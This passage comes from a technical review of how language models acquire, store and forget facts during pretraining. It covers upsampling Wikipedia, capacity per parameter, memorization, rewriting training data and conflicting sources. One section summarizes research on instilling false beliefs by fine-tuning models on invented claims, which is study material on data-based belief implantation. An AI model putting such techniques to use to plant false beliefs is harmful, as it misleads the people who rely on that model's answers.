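where c is the concentration of relevant text in the training stream, G the gain and D the decay. Below a critical concentration, the decay wins while φ is still small, and no practical amount of training gets the model going. The threshold then depends on the make-up of each training step and not on how the model divides its capacity.

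Both accounts predict that 3,000 exposures at too low a share will fail, but they differ on spacing. If only frequency and capacity mattered, a model should learn as much from bunched exposures as from the same number spread evenly. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Larger Models Learn More* by inserting two invented tasks, comparing arbitrary tokens according to a hidden order and a form of addition, into the training text of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. In one series they inserted N examples every N batches, with N between 1 and 100, which kept the overall frequency constant. The models did worse when the gaps were longer.

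The gaps between insertions hurt small models most. Small models made some progress after each insertion and lost it before the next, while larger models kept more and built on it. To see why, the researchers compared the updates from ordinary text with the direction that would improve the task. In a model of 20 million parameters, the similarity between the two varied widely, averaging 0.10 with a spread of 0.09. In a model of a billion parameters, it averaged below 0.0001 with a spread of 0.02, so ordinary text hardly disturbed what the model had learned about the task.

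Forgetting therefore seems to be part of the explanation, but it doesn't rule out the capacity argument. Huang and colleagues also proved a version of that argument for a simple linear model. If the model has room for N features, the best solution keeps the N with the highest product of task frequency and the feature's usefulness for that task. Larger models learn common text well enough that its updates become weak and don't overwrite what the model learned from rare text. Limited capacity and forgetting may therefore be parts of the same problem. But these tasks follow a general rule, unlike a fact such as a person's birthday, so the results may not carry over exactly to facts.

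### Learning more from half an encyclopedia

Gu and colleagues also looked for the threshold in existing open models. They used PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, and measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. For each model, they estimated how popular a subject must be before the model answers reliably. On logarithmic scales, this threshold fell roughly linearly with model size, as expected from a power law. Page views only approximate how often training text states a fact, and the models differed in their data as well as their size, so the result supports the general shape of the law more than any particular exponent.

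Their test on real Wikipedia biographies is more relevant to upsampling. They dropped half of the biographies at random and kept biographies' share of the training data the same, so each remaining one came up twice as often. The model learned four times as many facts. Since only half of the original facts remained, it must have learned at most about an eighth of the full set before. When most facts in a source are below the threshold, a developer can teach a model more of them by leaving some out.

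Random selection is a crude way to do this. In *Cram Less to Fit More*, Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) used the training loss to choose which texts to drop, aiming to limit the number of facts and even out how often each one appears. A model of 110 million parameters then memorized 1.3 times as many facts about Wikipedia entities as it did without this selection, matching a model of 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full text. Uneven frequencies are wasteful because a model gains little from another exposure to a fact it already knows, while it may need only slightly more exposure to learn a different one.

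These tests measure recall of facts from articles the model saw in training. The previous section's finding that fresh articles lower the loss more than repeats do is about articles the model never saw, so the two results need not conflict. The models were also very small for a source the size of Wikipedia. A model with hundreds of times as many parameters would have a much lower threshold, so dropping half of Wikipedia could keep it from learning many facts.

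### How much a model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li measured capacity by training models only on invented biographies and calculating how many bits of information their answers required. Models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which by their estimate is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain.

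*How much can language models memorize?* gives a higher capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter. This figure counts any information about the training data, in an experiment where the models had nothing general to learn, while the lower figure counts facts that a model can state when asked. An earlier version, *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), found that the total amount a model memorizes stays constant once it is full. With more data, the model memorizes less of each text, and more general knowledge replaces details of individual texts.

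A large model has ample room for an encyclopedia's facts, but they have to appear often enough in training for the model to learn them, and an encyclopedia is a tiny part of the training data. The model's architecture matters more when facts appear less often. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models built like Llama stored as much as GPT-2 models after 1,000 exposures but up to 1.3 times less after 100. A model can also lose facts when developers compress it after training. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it from 2 bits of knowledge per parameter to 0.7.

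### Low-value text and source markers

In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li took one eighth of the training tokens from the biographies they tested and the rest from biographies of 100 million other people, so many that the model never saw most of them. When the model saw each tested fact 100 times, adding this junk text cut its capacity for those facts by a factor of 20. Training longer on the same mix recovered most of the lost capacity.

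| Exposures to each useful fact | Capacity compared with 100 exposures and no junk |
|---|---|
| 100 | 20 times lower |
| 300 | 3 times lower |
| 600 | 1.5 times lower |
| 1,000 | 1.3 times lower |

More exposures helped here, although 3,000 of them did nothing for the small model in Gu and colleagues' test. A likely reason is that the junk contained almost nothing worth storing, while ordinary web text gives a model better uses for its capacity. The junk interfered with learning, but with enough time the model still learned the useful facts. If this is right, forgetting mainly determines how fast a model learns a fact, and competition for capacity determines whether it ever does.

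Text that repeats the same few facts is harmless by comparison. When the other seven eighths of the training text described only 1,000 people over and over, the model's capacity for useful facts didn't change. Web pages about the same famous painting should therefore interfere less with learning encyclopedia facts than pages of unrelated serial numbers.

The most practical result is that marking the useful source reduces this loss in capacity. When the researchers put a special token at the start of every useful biography, the loss after 100 exposures shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and after 300 exposures it disappeared. Nothing in the data identified the token as a sign of valuable text. The researchers compare this to putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph, which would take a developer almost no effort.

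Markers help with real web text too. According to *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), domain names such as en.wikipedia.org give about the right level of detail. Its tests, including some that replaced addresses with random strings, suggest that a marker works by grouping documents from the same source, though the exact mechanism is still a hypothesis. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), models that saw each page's address did as well on benchmarks after 60 billion tokens as ordinary models did after 100 billion. Quality and topic labels didn't help in that study, but *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that they can if they are detailed enough.

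These studies measured general performance, not recall of facts from the marked source. It is therefore still unknown whether a web address protects the facts in a real encyclopedia as well as the token protected those in invented biographies. It is also unknown whether a marker teaches the model to trust that source, a question a later section covers.

### From correlation to cause

How well a finished model recalls a fact closely tracks how often that fact appears in its training data. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 1,197 questions in 12 languages. For each fact, the study counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its object, such as France and Paris. After about 1.7 trillion tokens, the correlation between the logarithm of this count and the chance of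 a correct answer was 0.93. In English, accuracy reached about 80% after 209 billion tokens and hardly rose afterwards, as one would expect if how often a fact appears in the data matters more than how many times the model has seen it in total.

They also looked for the document count that best separates the facts the model recalls from those it doesn't. For English it was 108 documents, or about one document in every 16 billion tokens. The extrapolation above gives a similar figure for a model of this size, one exposure in every 26 billion tokens, but both figures are too rough for the agreement to mean much. Predicting recall from the 108-document threshold is right for 82% of the English facts, but predicting that the model recalls every fact would be right for about 80%. The model also failed to recall about 200 facts above the threshold.

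Recall could correlate with how often a fact appears in training without being caused by it. The capital of France differs from the capital of a small province in many ways besides frequency, and popular facts may be easier to learn. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that recall of scholarly references follows an S-shaped curve in model size and in how much has been published on a topic. It also warns that this kind of correlation can't establish the cause, which would require controlled pretraining.

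In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) took early checkpoints of OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, edited the next stretch of training text and trained the models on the edited version. To suppress facts that the models had originally learned in that stretch, they removed the documents that mention both a fact's subject and its object. Accuracy on these facts fell, but stayed 31 to 67 points above the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. The models failed to learn the facts at all only when the researchers removed every document that mentions either the subject or the object, which meant replacing 17% to 44% of the documents.

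Adding text had the opposite effect. Moving relevant documents to an earlier stretch of training, before the model had originally learned the answers, raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 12% to 59% on SciQ, a test of science questions, and from 14% to 54% on MMLU questions. Exposure therefore does cause learning, but documents that name both halves of a fact are only part of the cause. Many of the documents the search methods picked didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so better matching might have produced larger effects.

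Removing text could also lower recall because the model has less to train on. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) compared removing all Persian text about chosen subjects with removing random text, and attributes the drop in recall to the missing facts, not the smaller corpus. Facts can still reach a model through another language. Liu and colleagues found that their model could answer some questions in languages where the fact was rare, mostly because the same fact was common in English.

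Unlike these interventions, *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) repeated the same documents many times. It took a Llama model with a billion parameters that had already finished pretraining and trained it for 100 passes through documents about a set of entities. The loss on the documents fell and then levelled off, but recall of their facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. In shorter runs, entities that had been rare in pretraining showed little or no gain, and the models never learned some of them.

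This is the most direct evidence that more passes don't always teach a model more, but the training setup was unusual. The model trained on those documents without other web text mixed in, and the method adjusted only a small set of added parameters. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, recall kept improving up to 1,000 exposures, possibly because most of their biographies were reworded each time instead of repeated verbatim.

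### Which facts gain from extra passes

If the threshold account is roughly right, extra passes over an encyclopedia make the most difference to facts that are just short of the threshold. By the extrapolation above, a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 390 exposures to learn a fact in a run of 10 trillion tokens. It would learn the height of the mountain discussed earlier without any upsampling, because the height appears in three Wikipedia articles and 5,000 web passages. The village's population, which appears in a single article, would go from one exposure to four, still far too few for the model to learn it.

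For a fact that three articles state, going from one pass to four adds nine exposures. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this matters only if the fact already had between 381 and 389 exposures. A 70-billion-parameter model needs only about 27 exposures to learn a fact, so the extra passes matter for facts with 18 to 26. Nine exposures are a much larger fraction of the number needed in this model, and the facts it gains are mostly ones that the web mentions a handful of times. In a still larger model, a few passes might be enough for the village too. Real thresholds are less sharp than this, and some facts are easier to learn than others, but a few extra passes should still teach large models more new facts than small ones.

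If a developer doubles the training tokens but keeps the number of passes over an encyclopedia the same, every fact found only there comes up half as often per token. To keep the frequency the same, the developer has to double the passes too or add exposures another way, such as by having a model rewrite the articles.

### What the repeated facts displace

Storing more encyclopedia facts leaves less capacity for everything else. In the simple model that Huang and colleagues analyzed, a new feature permanently replaces an old one only if it is more useful for lowering the loss, and it replaces the least useful one. By analogy, a language model should first lose whatever helps least to lower its loss, such as facts from web pages or reference works that the developer didn't repeat. Nobody seems to have traced which facts a model loses when a developer upsamples Wikipedia.

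If a model learns ten million more facts from extra passes, each the size of a date of birth (16 bits), they take up 160 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, that is the capacity of about 80 million parameters. This is about 0.1% of a 70-billion-parameter model, but more than the total capacity of the 70-million-parameter model in Gu and colleagues' experiment.

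## Remembering the wording and knowing the fact

A model can store a sentence without being able to use the fact in it. Verbatim memorization means reproducing a training passage word for word. Researchers usually test for it by giving the model the opening of a passage and checking whether it continues with the original words. Factual recall means answering a question that may look nothing like the passage. As Allen-Zhu and Li point out, a model might complete a memorized sentence about Abraham Lincoln's birthplace with Hodgenville, Kentucky, and still fail when asked which city he was born in.

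A model trained on text saying that A is B may be able to say what A is but not which thing is B, a failure that Berglund and colleagues (2023) called the reversal curse. Suppose an encyclopedia article about an architect says that she designed a certain bridge. Each repetition of the article mentions the architect before the bridge, so the model isn't trained to name the architect when given the bridge unless another text puts the bridge first.

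### How copying grows with repetition

Early studies of copying relied on duplicates already in web text. Carlini and colleagues (2022) found that verbatim memorization rises log-linearly with the number of copies, according to *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicates. Going from four copies to eight therefore adds about as much as going from one to two. Larger models memorize more, and longer prompts bring out more of the memorized text. A near copy counts for about 0.8 of an exact copy, so a lightly edited mirror of a Wikipedia article still helps a model memorize the original.

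Hernandez and colleagues (2022) found that when they repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, so that it made up 10% of the training tokens, a model with 800 million parameters performed only about as well as one half its size. An encyclopedia that makes up a fraction of a percent of a run is far from those conditions. Models also rarely copy text they have seen only a few times. *Position* (2025), a privacy paper, argues that text a model has seen fewer than four times poses little risk of being reproduced word for word. The published recipes make 0.7 to about six passes over Wikipedia, so some are below four and others above it, even before counting copies on other sites.

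Much of the text that repeats naturally is licenses and other boilerplate, which is easy to predict anyway. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that models can even complete some texts whose exact wording they never saw in training, so a correct completion doesn't prove that the model stored a copy. Newer studies therefore insert texts a known number of times. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) filters out book excerpts that an existing model has already memorized, then inserts 12 groups of 2,810 excerpts into web text between 1 and 128 times. *FictionalQA* (2025) uses invented documents, which models could hardly complete before training. With repeated training, the models quickly memorized these documents, even with web text mixed in, while their loss on other invented documents fell and then rose.

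Repetition doesn't always lead to recitation, however. *Apertus* (2025) describes open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on data that included book passages repeated up to 128 times. Tests found no verbatim memorization of these passages, even with prompts of 5,000 tokens. The paper attributes this to a training method that leaves some tokens out of the loss, so the model is never trained to reproduce a passage as an unbroken whole. This method could also keep the model from learning some facts. If training skipped the population figure in every copy of a village's article, the model wouldn't learn the figure from further passes, and a test of copying wouldn't reveal the gap.

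### One wording against many

An experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li most clearly separates remembering the wording from knowing the fact. They wrote biographies for 100,000 invented people, each with six sentences in a fixed order that gave details such as date of birth, university and employer. They trained models from scratch on all the biographies, then on questions about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half.

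The models had memorized the biographies almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each detail with over 99% accuracy. But they correctly answered only 9.7% of questions about people whose questions they hadn't seen. More than half of those correct answers were dates of birth, which always came directly after the name in the biographies. A model with 682 million parameters also failed, even after seeing every biography 1,350 times.

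Changing the biographies helped far more than repeating them.

| Versions of each biography | Correct answers about unseen people |
|---|---|
| One wording, one order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, one order | 41% |
| One wording, five orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, shuffled | 96.6% |

To see what had gone wrong, the researchers trained a simple classifier to read details about a person from the model's internal state at different points in the biography. When the model had trained on a single wording of each biography, the classifier could hardly do better than chance on the employer until just before the text named it. The model had learned something like "a person born on this date who studied at this university works for this company". That is enough to recite the biography, but not to answer a question that gives only the person's name. When the model had trained on five shuffled versions,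 the classifier could read all six details almost perfectly before the text had given any of them.

Shuffling the same sentences worked better than rewording them in a fixed order, so the training text needs to present a fact without always putting the same details before it, but not necessarily in new words. Well-known facts already get this variety because many other texts state them. The village's population doesn't, so extra passes are least effective for the facts that depend on them most.

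Real models probably do better on such facts than this experiment suggests. When Allen-Zhu and Li included several varied biographies for only some of the people, the model's accuracy also rose for people with a single biography. Similarly, a model trained on many descriptions of large cities may learn to associate facts with the names of villages.

Varied text also helps a model use a fact, not just state it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares training on repeated statements of each fact with training on restatements, questions and answers, and implications. Models trained on repeated statements did worse on questions that required applying a fact, combining it with others or reasoning about a counterfactual, though their answers were often approximately correct.

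### How fast repeated facts fade

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller advantage for varied wording. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo models at several stages and inserted 120 passages on invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times in identical form, once every 100 training steps, while others were paraphrased anew each time.

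The researchers then tracked the probability the model gave to a key phrase in the original sentence, in a reworded sentence and in a sentence that combined several facts. Identical copies raised all three probabilities more at first, but those gains faded faster, and by step 2,000 the two methods were about equal.

Between steps t₁ and t₂, the fraction of the gain that the model retained fell by roughly

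a × log(t₂ / t₁)

so that each tenfold increase in the time since the last exposure cost the same fraction. A higher a means faster forgetting. In a 7-billion-parameter model early in pretraining, a for the original sentences was 0.26 after identical copies and 0.20 after paraphrases. For reworded sentences the values were 0.24 and 0.20. Late in pretraining, the values for reworded sentences were equal at 0.21, and for sentences that combined facts, the identical copies faded more slowly. This is weak evidence against repeating an encyclopedia near the end of a run, which is when many developers do it.

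Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, attribute much of the disagreement to differences in batch size, the number of text sequences a model processes before each adjustment to its weights. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96, while Chang and colleagues used 2,048. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with a batch size of 64 got better at questions requiring inference during about the first 20 exposures to the same documents, then quickly got worse. It kept improving for about 40 exposures when training cycled through the original and nine paraphrases of each document.

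At a batch size of 256, identical copies did nearly as well as paraphrases on these questions. Larger batches mix more ordinary text into each weight update, which seems to prevent overfitting as paraphrases do. Pretraining runs use large batches, so plain repetition should do less harm there than in small experiments. In a 1-billion-parameter model, paraphrasing was slightly harmful.

According to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), exact repeats reduced how much a source passage helped models predict related text (a change of −0.81 nats), while restatements increased it (+0.80 nats). Both effects were much smaller when the two passages were in separate stretches of training text. Successive passes over an encyclopedia are usually billions of tokens apart, so this harm is more likely to come from duplicates within a document.

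### Learning how to answer

Questions in the training data can make up for a lack of varied wording. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models simultaneously on the single-wording biographies and on questions about half of the people. Accuracy on questions about the other half rose from 9.7% to 86.6%.

Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, looked for the reason in models with 2.8 to 4 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on biographies of 10,000 invented people and on questions about half of them, either one after the other or mixed together. The models stored the biographies either way, but accuracy on questions about the other half was more than 38 points higher with mixed training.

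In mixed training, a biography and a question about the same person pushed the model's internal state in similar directions, so the question came to produce a state close to the one in which the model had stored the fact. For one of the six details in a Llama model, 76% of cases passed the researchers' similarity threshold after mixed training, compared with 20% after two-stage training. The model trained in two stages relied on all the text before a detail, most of which is missing from a question.

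The questions don't have to be about the facts the developer wants the model to recall. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) kept 300 test facts as plain statements and wrote a fraction of the other facts as requests. It then tested the 300 facts in two formats that never appeared in training, a list and a statement ending in a colon.

| Facts written as requests | Correct in list format | Correct after a colon |
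|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 12.2% | 50.8% |
| 5% | 38.1% | 71.8% |
| 20% | 74.4% | 88.0% |
| None, but 5% as reworded statements | 0.3% | 6.2% |

Rewording statements hardly helped here, but a few examples of retrieving other facts helped a lot. Web text contains many questions and answers, so ordinary pretraining gives a model some practice at retrieving facts. Such a model may therefore be able to recall facts from a repeated article, even though the models trained only on biographies could only recite the text they had seen.

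### Repeating an article or rewriting it

The main alternative to repeating an article is having a model rephrase it. In tests on real Wikipedia facts, rephrasing has mostly worked better than plain repetition, but the size of the advantage varies greatly.

In *Bidirectional LMs are Better Knowledge Memorizers?*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) report the worst result for repetition. They collected 12,290 recent facts from Wikipedia's "Did you know" section and trained existing models on 1,000 copies of each. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 1.9% of direct questions correctly before this training and 1.5% afterwards. Training on generated questions and answers instead raised its score to 6.9%, and raised a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 0.5% to 16.9%.

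These numbers make repetition look weaker than it is, because the training also damaged the models more generally. The smaller model's accuracy on older, unrelated facts fell from 28% to 0.5% after the 1,000 copies. In a separate test with only 1,000 facts, more copies improved most scores, but the gains levelled off after about 6,000 copies. Some models in that test fill in hidden words, and the hidden words could differ between copies, so those models weren't always seeing exact repeats.

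Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, got better results from repetition and much better ones from rewriting. In Active Reading, a model proposes ways to study an article, such as making a timeline or linking it to related facts, then writes new training text using each of them. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the Wikipedia articles behind 3,449 questions from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. They mixed in 10% ordinary web text and trained for 20,000 steps with each method.

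| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.4% |
| Articles repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 66.3% |

The last figure is as good as the original model's score of 65.9% with the relevant articles in its prompt. The Active Reading prompt described the type of test the model would face, but the score was still 63.3% without that hint. In a sample of 100 questions, most were answerable from the text each method generated, so the other methods did not simply omit the answers. Paraphrases soon became repetitive, and generating more of them helped little.

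Rewriting all of Wikipedia gave a smaller improvement. Lin and colleagues rewrote 6 million articles into a trillion tokens and trained the same Llama model on four passes over them, along with an equal amount of ordinary text. Its score on the whole of SimpleQA rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, close to the 24.9% of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. On Natural Questions, which covers more commonly asked facts, its score rose only from 29.0% to 31.2%. The result shows that an 8-billion-parameter model can learn many more obscure facts than it normally does. However, the rewritten text was at least 100 times the size of English Wikipedia, and the researchers did not train a comparison model on the same number of tokens of plain Wikipedia, so it is unclear how much of the gain repetition alone could have achieved.

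The Chinese company Moonshot compared repetition with rewriting more directly for the model in *Kimi K2* (2025), which has a trillion parameters and was pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens. According to *kimi K2*, a set of online notes on the model, accuracy on SimpleQA was 23.8% when the text was repeated and 28.9% when it was rewritten ten times. The 5.1-point difference is about half the gain Lin and colleagues got from paraphrasing. For the actual training data, Moonshot rewrote its knowledge texts at most twice, according to *How Rewriting Training Data Improved Kimi K2's Performance* (2025).

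The kind of rewriting matters more than the number of new wordings. Lee and colleagues took 36 recent scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports and had a model rewrite each as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers. They then resumed pretraining a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at a batch size of 1,024, keeping the number of tokens about the documents the same in every version. The log probability in the table measures how readily the model produces an exact phrase from the original, and values closer to zero are better.

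| Text added in training | Correct multiple-choice answers | Log probability of the exact phrase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | −16.30 |
| Original only | 37.2% | −10.00 |
| Original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | −10.33 |
| Original, paraphrases and new formats | 40.3% | −9.56 |
| New formats only | 42.3% | −11.99 |

The model trained without the originals was the best at choosing the right answer but, among the trained models, the worst at producing the original phrase. A developer who judged the training by how well the models reproduced the phrases would have picked the wrong text. The gains are modest and come from only 100 training steps.

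### Errors from the rewriter

A model that rewrites encyclopedia articles can introduce mistakes, and it writes everything in its own style. If it puts the same wrong date in ten versions of an article, training another model on those versions repeats the error ten times.

Using a more knowledgeable rewriter doesn't seem to help much, because the article supplies the facts and the rewriter mainly has to preserve them. Lee and colleagues tried 11 versions of the rewriting process with models of different sizes and strengths. Factual accuracy was between 38.5% and 40.5% for all of them, compared with 37.7% for paraphrases, and it didn't rise with the rewriter's own knowledge of the subjects. Lin and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model learned slightly less from text written by a 70-billion-parameter model than from text it had written itself (62.3% against 66.3%).

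Developers can also train a rewriter to be faithful, as *RePro* (2025) does with web pages. Training its smaller rewriter and using it to process 72 billion tokens took 727 hours of computing on a single H100 chip. The rewritten pages gave better results than training for longer on the best 40% of the original text with the same total computing power.

These results show that rewriting does more good than harm on average, but they don't rule out that it also gives models many new false beliefs. The researchers asked questions whose answers they knew from the originals and didn't search the trained models for errors that the rewriter had added. A trillion tokens is roughly 40 billion sentences, so an error in one of every thousand would produce 40 million false sentences. Scattered errors should do limited damage, since most other versions of the article would contradict each one. A systematic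 error, such as always replacing an old place name with the wrong modern one, would be more dangerous because the model would see it as consistently as a true fact.

Lee and colleagues repeated their test with tutorials and discussions that people had written about two of the documents, and the benefit again grew with model size. So the gains don't seem to depend on the style of machine-written text, though two documents are too few to be sure.

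### When more passes teach only the wording

The number of passes after which a model stops learning facts and memorizes only the wording of sentences varies. In the small-batch test, this happened after about 20 exposures, but in the earlier experiment with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, recall peaked after three to five passes. Both involved intensive training on a few documents. In a large pretraining run, with ordinary text between the copies, five or six passes over an encyclopedia probably still help the model learn facts that also appear elsewhere in other words. Twenty passes, the number that minimized held-out loss in one of the German experiments, would be much riskier.

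A developer can look for the point where repetition stops helping the model learn facts by comparing the loss on the repeated articles with accuracy on reworded questions about them, including questions that reverse the order of the original sentence. If the loss keeps falling while accuracy stays flat, the model is learning only the wording from the extra passes, which may also make it overconfident. For a fact that appears in a single sentence, a few faithful rewrites, including some in the form of questions, would probably be a better use of tokens than a sixth identical copy.

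## When the repeated source and other texts disagree

The village's population appears in a single article, so nothing else in the training data contradicts it. For many other facts, sources disagree. If an encyclopedia dates a bridge to 1848 and three web pages date it to 1852, the model divides its probability between the two years, and each extra pass over the encyclopedia shifts more of it to 1848.

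The size of the shift is easy to work out if nothing in the surrounding text reveals which source the model is reading. Suppose the encyclopedia gives answer A once, other texts give answer B k times, and the model makes r passes over the encyclopedia but only one over the rest. If A gets probability p and B gets the remainder, the total loss on these answers is

−r log p − k log(1 − p)

This is lowest when r/p = k/(1 − p), which gives

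p = r / (r + k)

With k = 3, the best probability for A is 25% after one pass, 57% after four and 77% after ten. The probability rises gradually, but the most likely answer switches from B to A at the fourth pass, so checking only the model's top answer would miss the effect of the second pass and make the change look sudden.

Repeating the web pages as well cancels part of the effect of repeating Wikipedia. The Soofi S recipe planned five passes over English Wikipedia and up to three over the best English web pages. If the three pages about the bridge each got three passes, k would be 9, and the encyclopedia's date would get 36% instead of 63%.

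The result also depends on whether the other texts agree with each other. If each web page gives a different wrong year, 1848 still gets only 25% after one pass, the same as each wrong year. After two passes it leads with 40%, against 20% for each wrong year. So a few passes are enough to outweigh scattered mistakes, but a mistake that many pages share takes more passes.

### Whether the true answer has an advantage

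The formula doesn't depend on which answer is true, but a true answer could still have an advantage if it fits better with everything else the model learns. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

When the training data had one random error for each correct solution, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the total probability it assigned to the correct solution and all the possible wrong ones. Matching the frequencies in the data would have given 50%. With four random errors for each correct solution, matching the frequencies would have given 20%, and the model gave 36%. But when every wrong solution followed the same false rule, the correct one got only about 49%, so it had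 no advantage over the consistent error.

Frequency mattered a lot when the errors were consistent. When the false rule made up 60% of the solutions in training, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of test pairs, and at 80% it preferred it in 90%. These figures measure how often the model gave the false solution a higher probability than the correct one, not how probable each was, so they support the direction the formula predicts but not its exact values.

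Krestnikov also altered 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs by swapping names consistently, for example replacing every "France" with "Japan". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text preferred the original in 46% to 49% of pairs, slightly below chance. These models had trained on little else, so almost no other text contradicted the swapped names. A large model trained on many other texts about France might still prefer the original.

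A cleaner test of the formula would use facts that a model can't work out from a rule. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) trained a model on biographies of 2,000 invented people, 1,000 of whom also had a second biography that contradicted the first. The paper aimed to find where in the network the conflict is located, but the same design could test r/(r + k) directly if the number of copies of each version were varied.

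### Answers that depend on context

A model can usually distinguish an encyclopedia from a forum post by its style or by a web address at the top. It can then lower its loss further by learning both dates, giving 1848 in encyclopedic text and 1852 elsewhere. When the model separates the contexts this way, extra passes over the encyclopedia don't change which probabilities minimize the loss in either context, and can only help the model learn the encyclopedia's date.

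A user's question looks like neither an encyclopedia article nor a typical web page, so the model may answer it with either date. If it answers 1852 for nearly every wording of the question, that is its belief. If it gives each date for half of the wordings, it has no single belief about the bridge, and an accurate description would list both answers and the contexts that produce each. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* similarly describes models in general as having a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp beliefs.

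A model sometimes uses a claim outside the context where it learned it. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents about invented claims, such as the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of texts.) Each document had warnings that the story was false, placed both before and after it. The table shows how often a 397-billion-parameter model then answered as if the claims were true.

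| Training documents | Answers in line with the false claim |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.5% |
| Claim stated as true | 92.4% |
| Claim with warnings around it | 88.6% |
| Claim with corrections giving the true version | 39.9% |
| Denial in the same sentence as the claim | 0% and 7% (two claims) |

When the researchers put the documents with warnings in the prompt instead of training on them, the figure was 15.3%. The model could interpret the warnings in its prompt, but training on documents with warnings instilled the claim almost as well as training on documents without them. If models can learn a claim despite explicit warnings, an encyclopedic style probably won't confine a claim to encyclopedic contexts.

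Ordinary pretraining seems to separate contexts better than this, since models treat Harry Potter as fictional. One of the researchers suggested in a discussion of the paper that they do so because many documents coherently describe him as a character in books and films. The bridge has no such documents, so unless some text explains that sources disagree about its date, the model has to learn the distinction from style alone.

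### Old and new versions of an article

Many contradictions arise because the world has changed. A model may train on this year's Wikipedia and also on copies of older versions from other sites. *Dated Data* (2024) tested how well models predicted versions of the same resource from different dates, and took the best-predicted version as the model's effective cutoff. The effective cutoff often differed greatly from the one the developer reported. The study found that this happened because deduplication left problems in the training data and because recent web crawls contained a lot of older text.

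Upsampling a recent encyclopedia may not do much about this. Suppose 20 texts name a former chief executive and five name the successor. If the encyclopedia names the successor, the formula gives the successor a probability of 23% after one pass and 31% after four, and the successor becomes the more likely answer only after more than 15 passes. If the encyclopedia is out of date, going from one pass to four lowers the successor's probability from 19% to 17%.

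But articles often include dates, which let a model learn both versions. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, collected 8,746 cases in which a position such as head of state or chief executive changed hands. They asked four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters about the current holder, with and without a date in the question. In 4% to 10% of the cases where a model could produce the newer name, it preferred the older name when the question had no date but the newer name when the question included one.

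In these conflicts, the models gave the newer name 61% to 81% of the time when a date was put in front of the question. This rate is partly due to selection, because the researchers counted a case only if a dated question favoured the newer name. Stronger evidence that the models had stored both names is that copying the internal state at a single layer from the dated question into the undated one changed the answer in 72% to 85% of cases.

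Hossain and colleagues suggest that models give the older name because it appeared more often in training. They tested this only indirectly, by comparing models of different sizes and families, and didn't count how often each name appeared. Their explanation fits the formula, but they haven't shown that repeating an old article causes outdated answers.

Some outdated answers have nothing to do with repetition. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes models that name someone who left office before the training cutoff from models that name the person who held office at the cutoff but has since left. More passes over a recent article could help with the first error, but no training text could have corrected the second.

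### Errors and contradictions inside Wikipedia

Wikipedia also contradicts itself. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) describes CLAIRE, a tool that helps people find conflicting statements in different parts of an encyclopedia. The researchers built a test set, WIKICOLLIDE, from inconsistencies in English Wikipedia. Earlier work had mostly compared pairs of sentences or searched within a single document, which misses conflicts between distant articles.

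When two Wikipedia articles contradict each other, repeating Wikipedia repeats both claims. Suppose one article gives the right date for a battle, another gives a wrong one, and three web pages give the right one. After one pass, the right date has four of the five exposures, or 80%. If only Wikipedia is repeated, the right date has seven of 11 exposures after four passes, or 64%, and 57% after ten. The web pages that could have resolved the contradiction make up a smaller share of the exposures with each pass.

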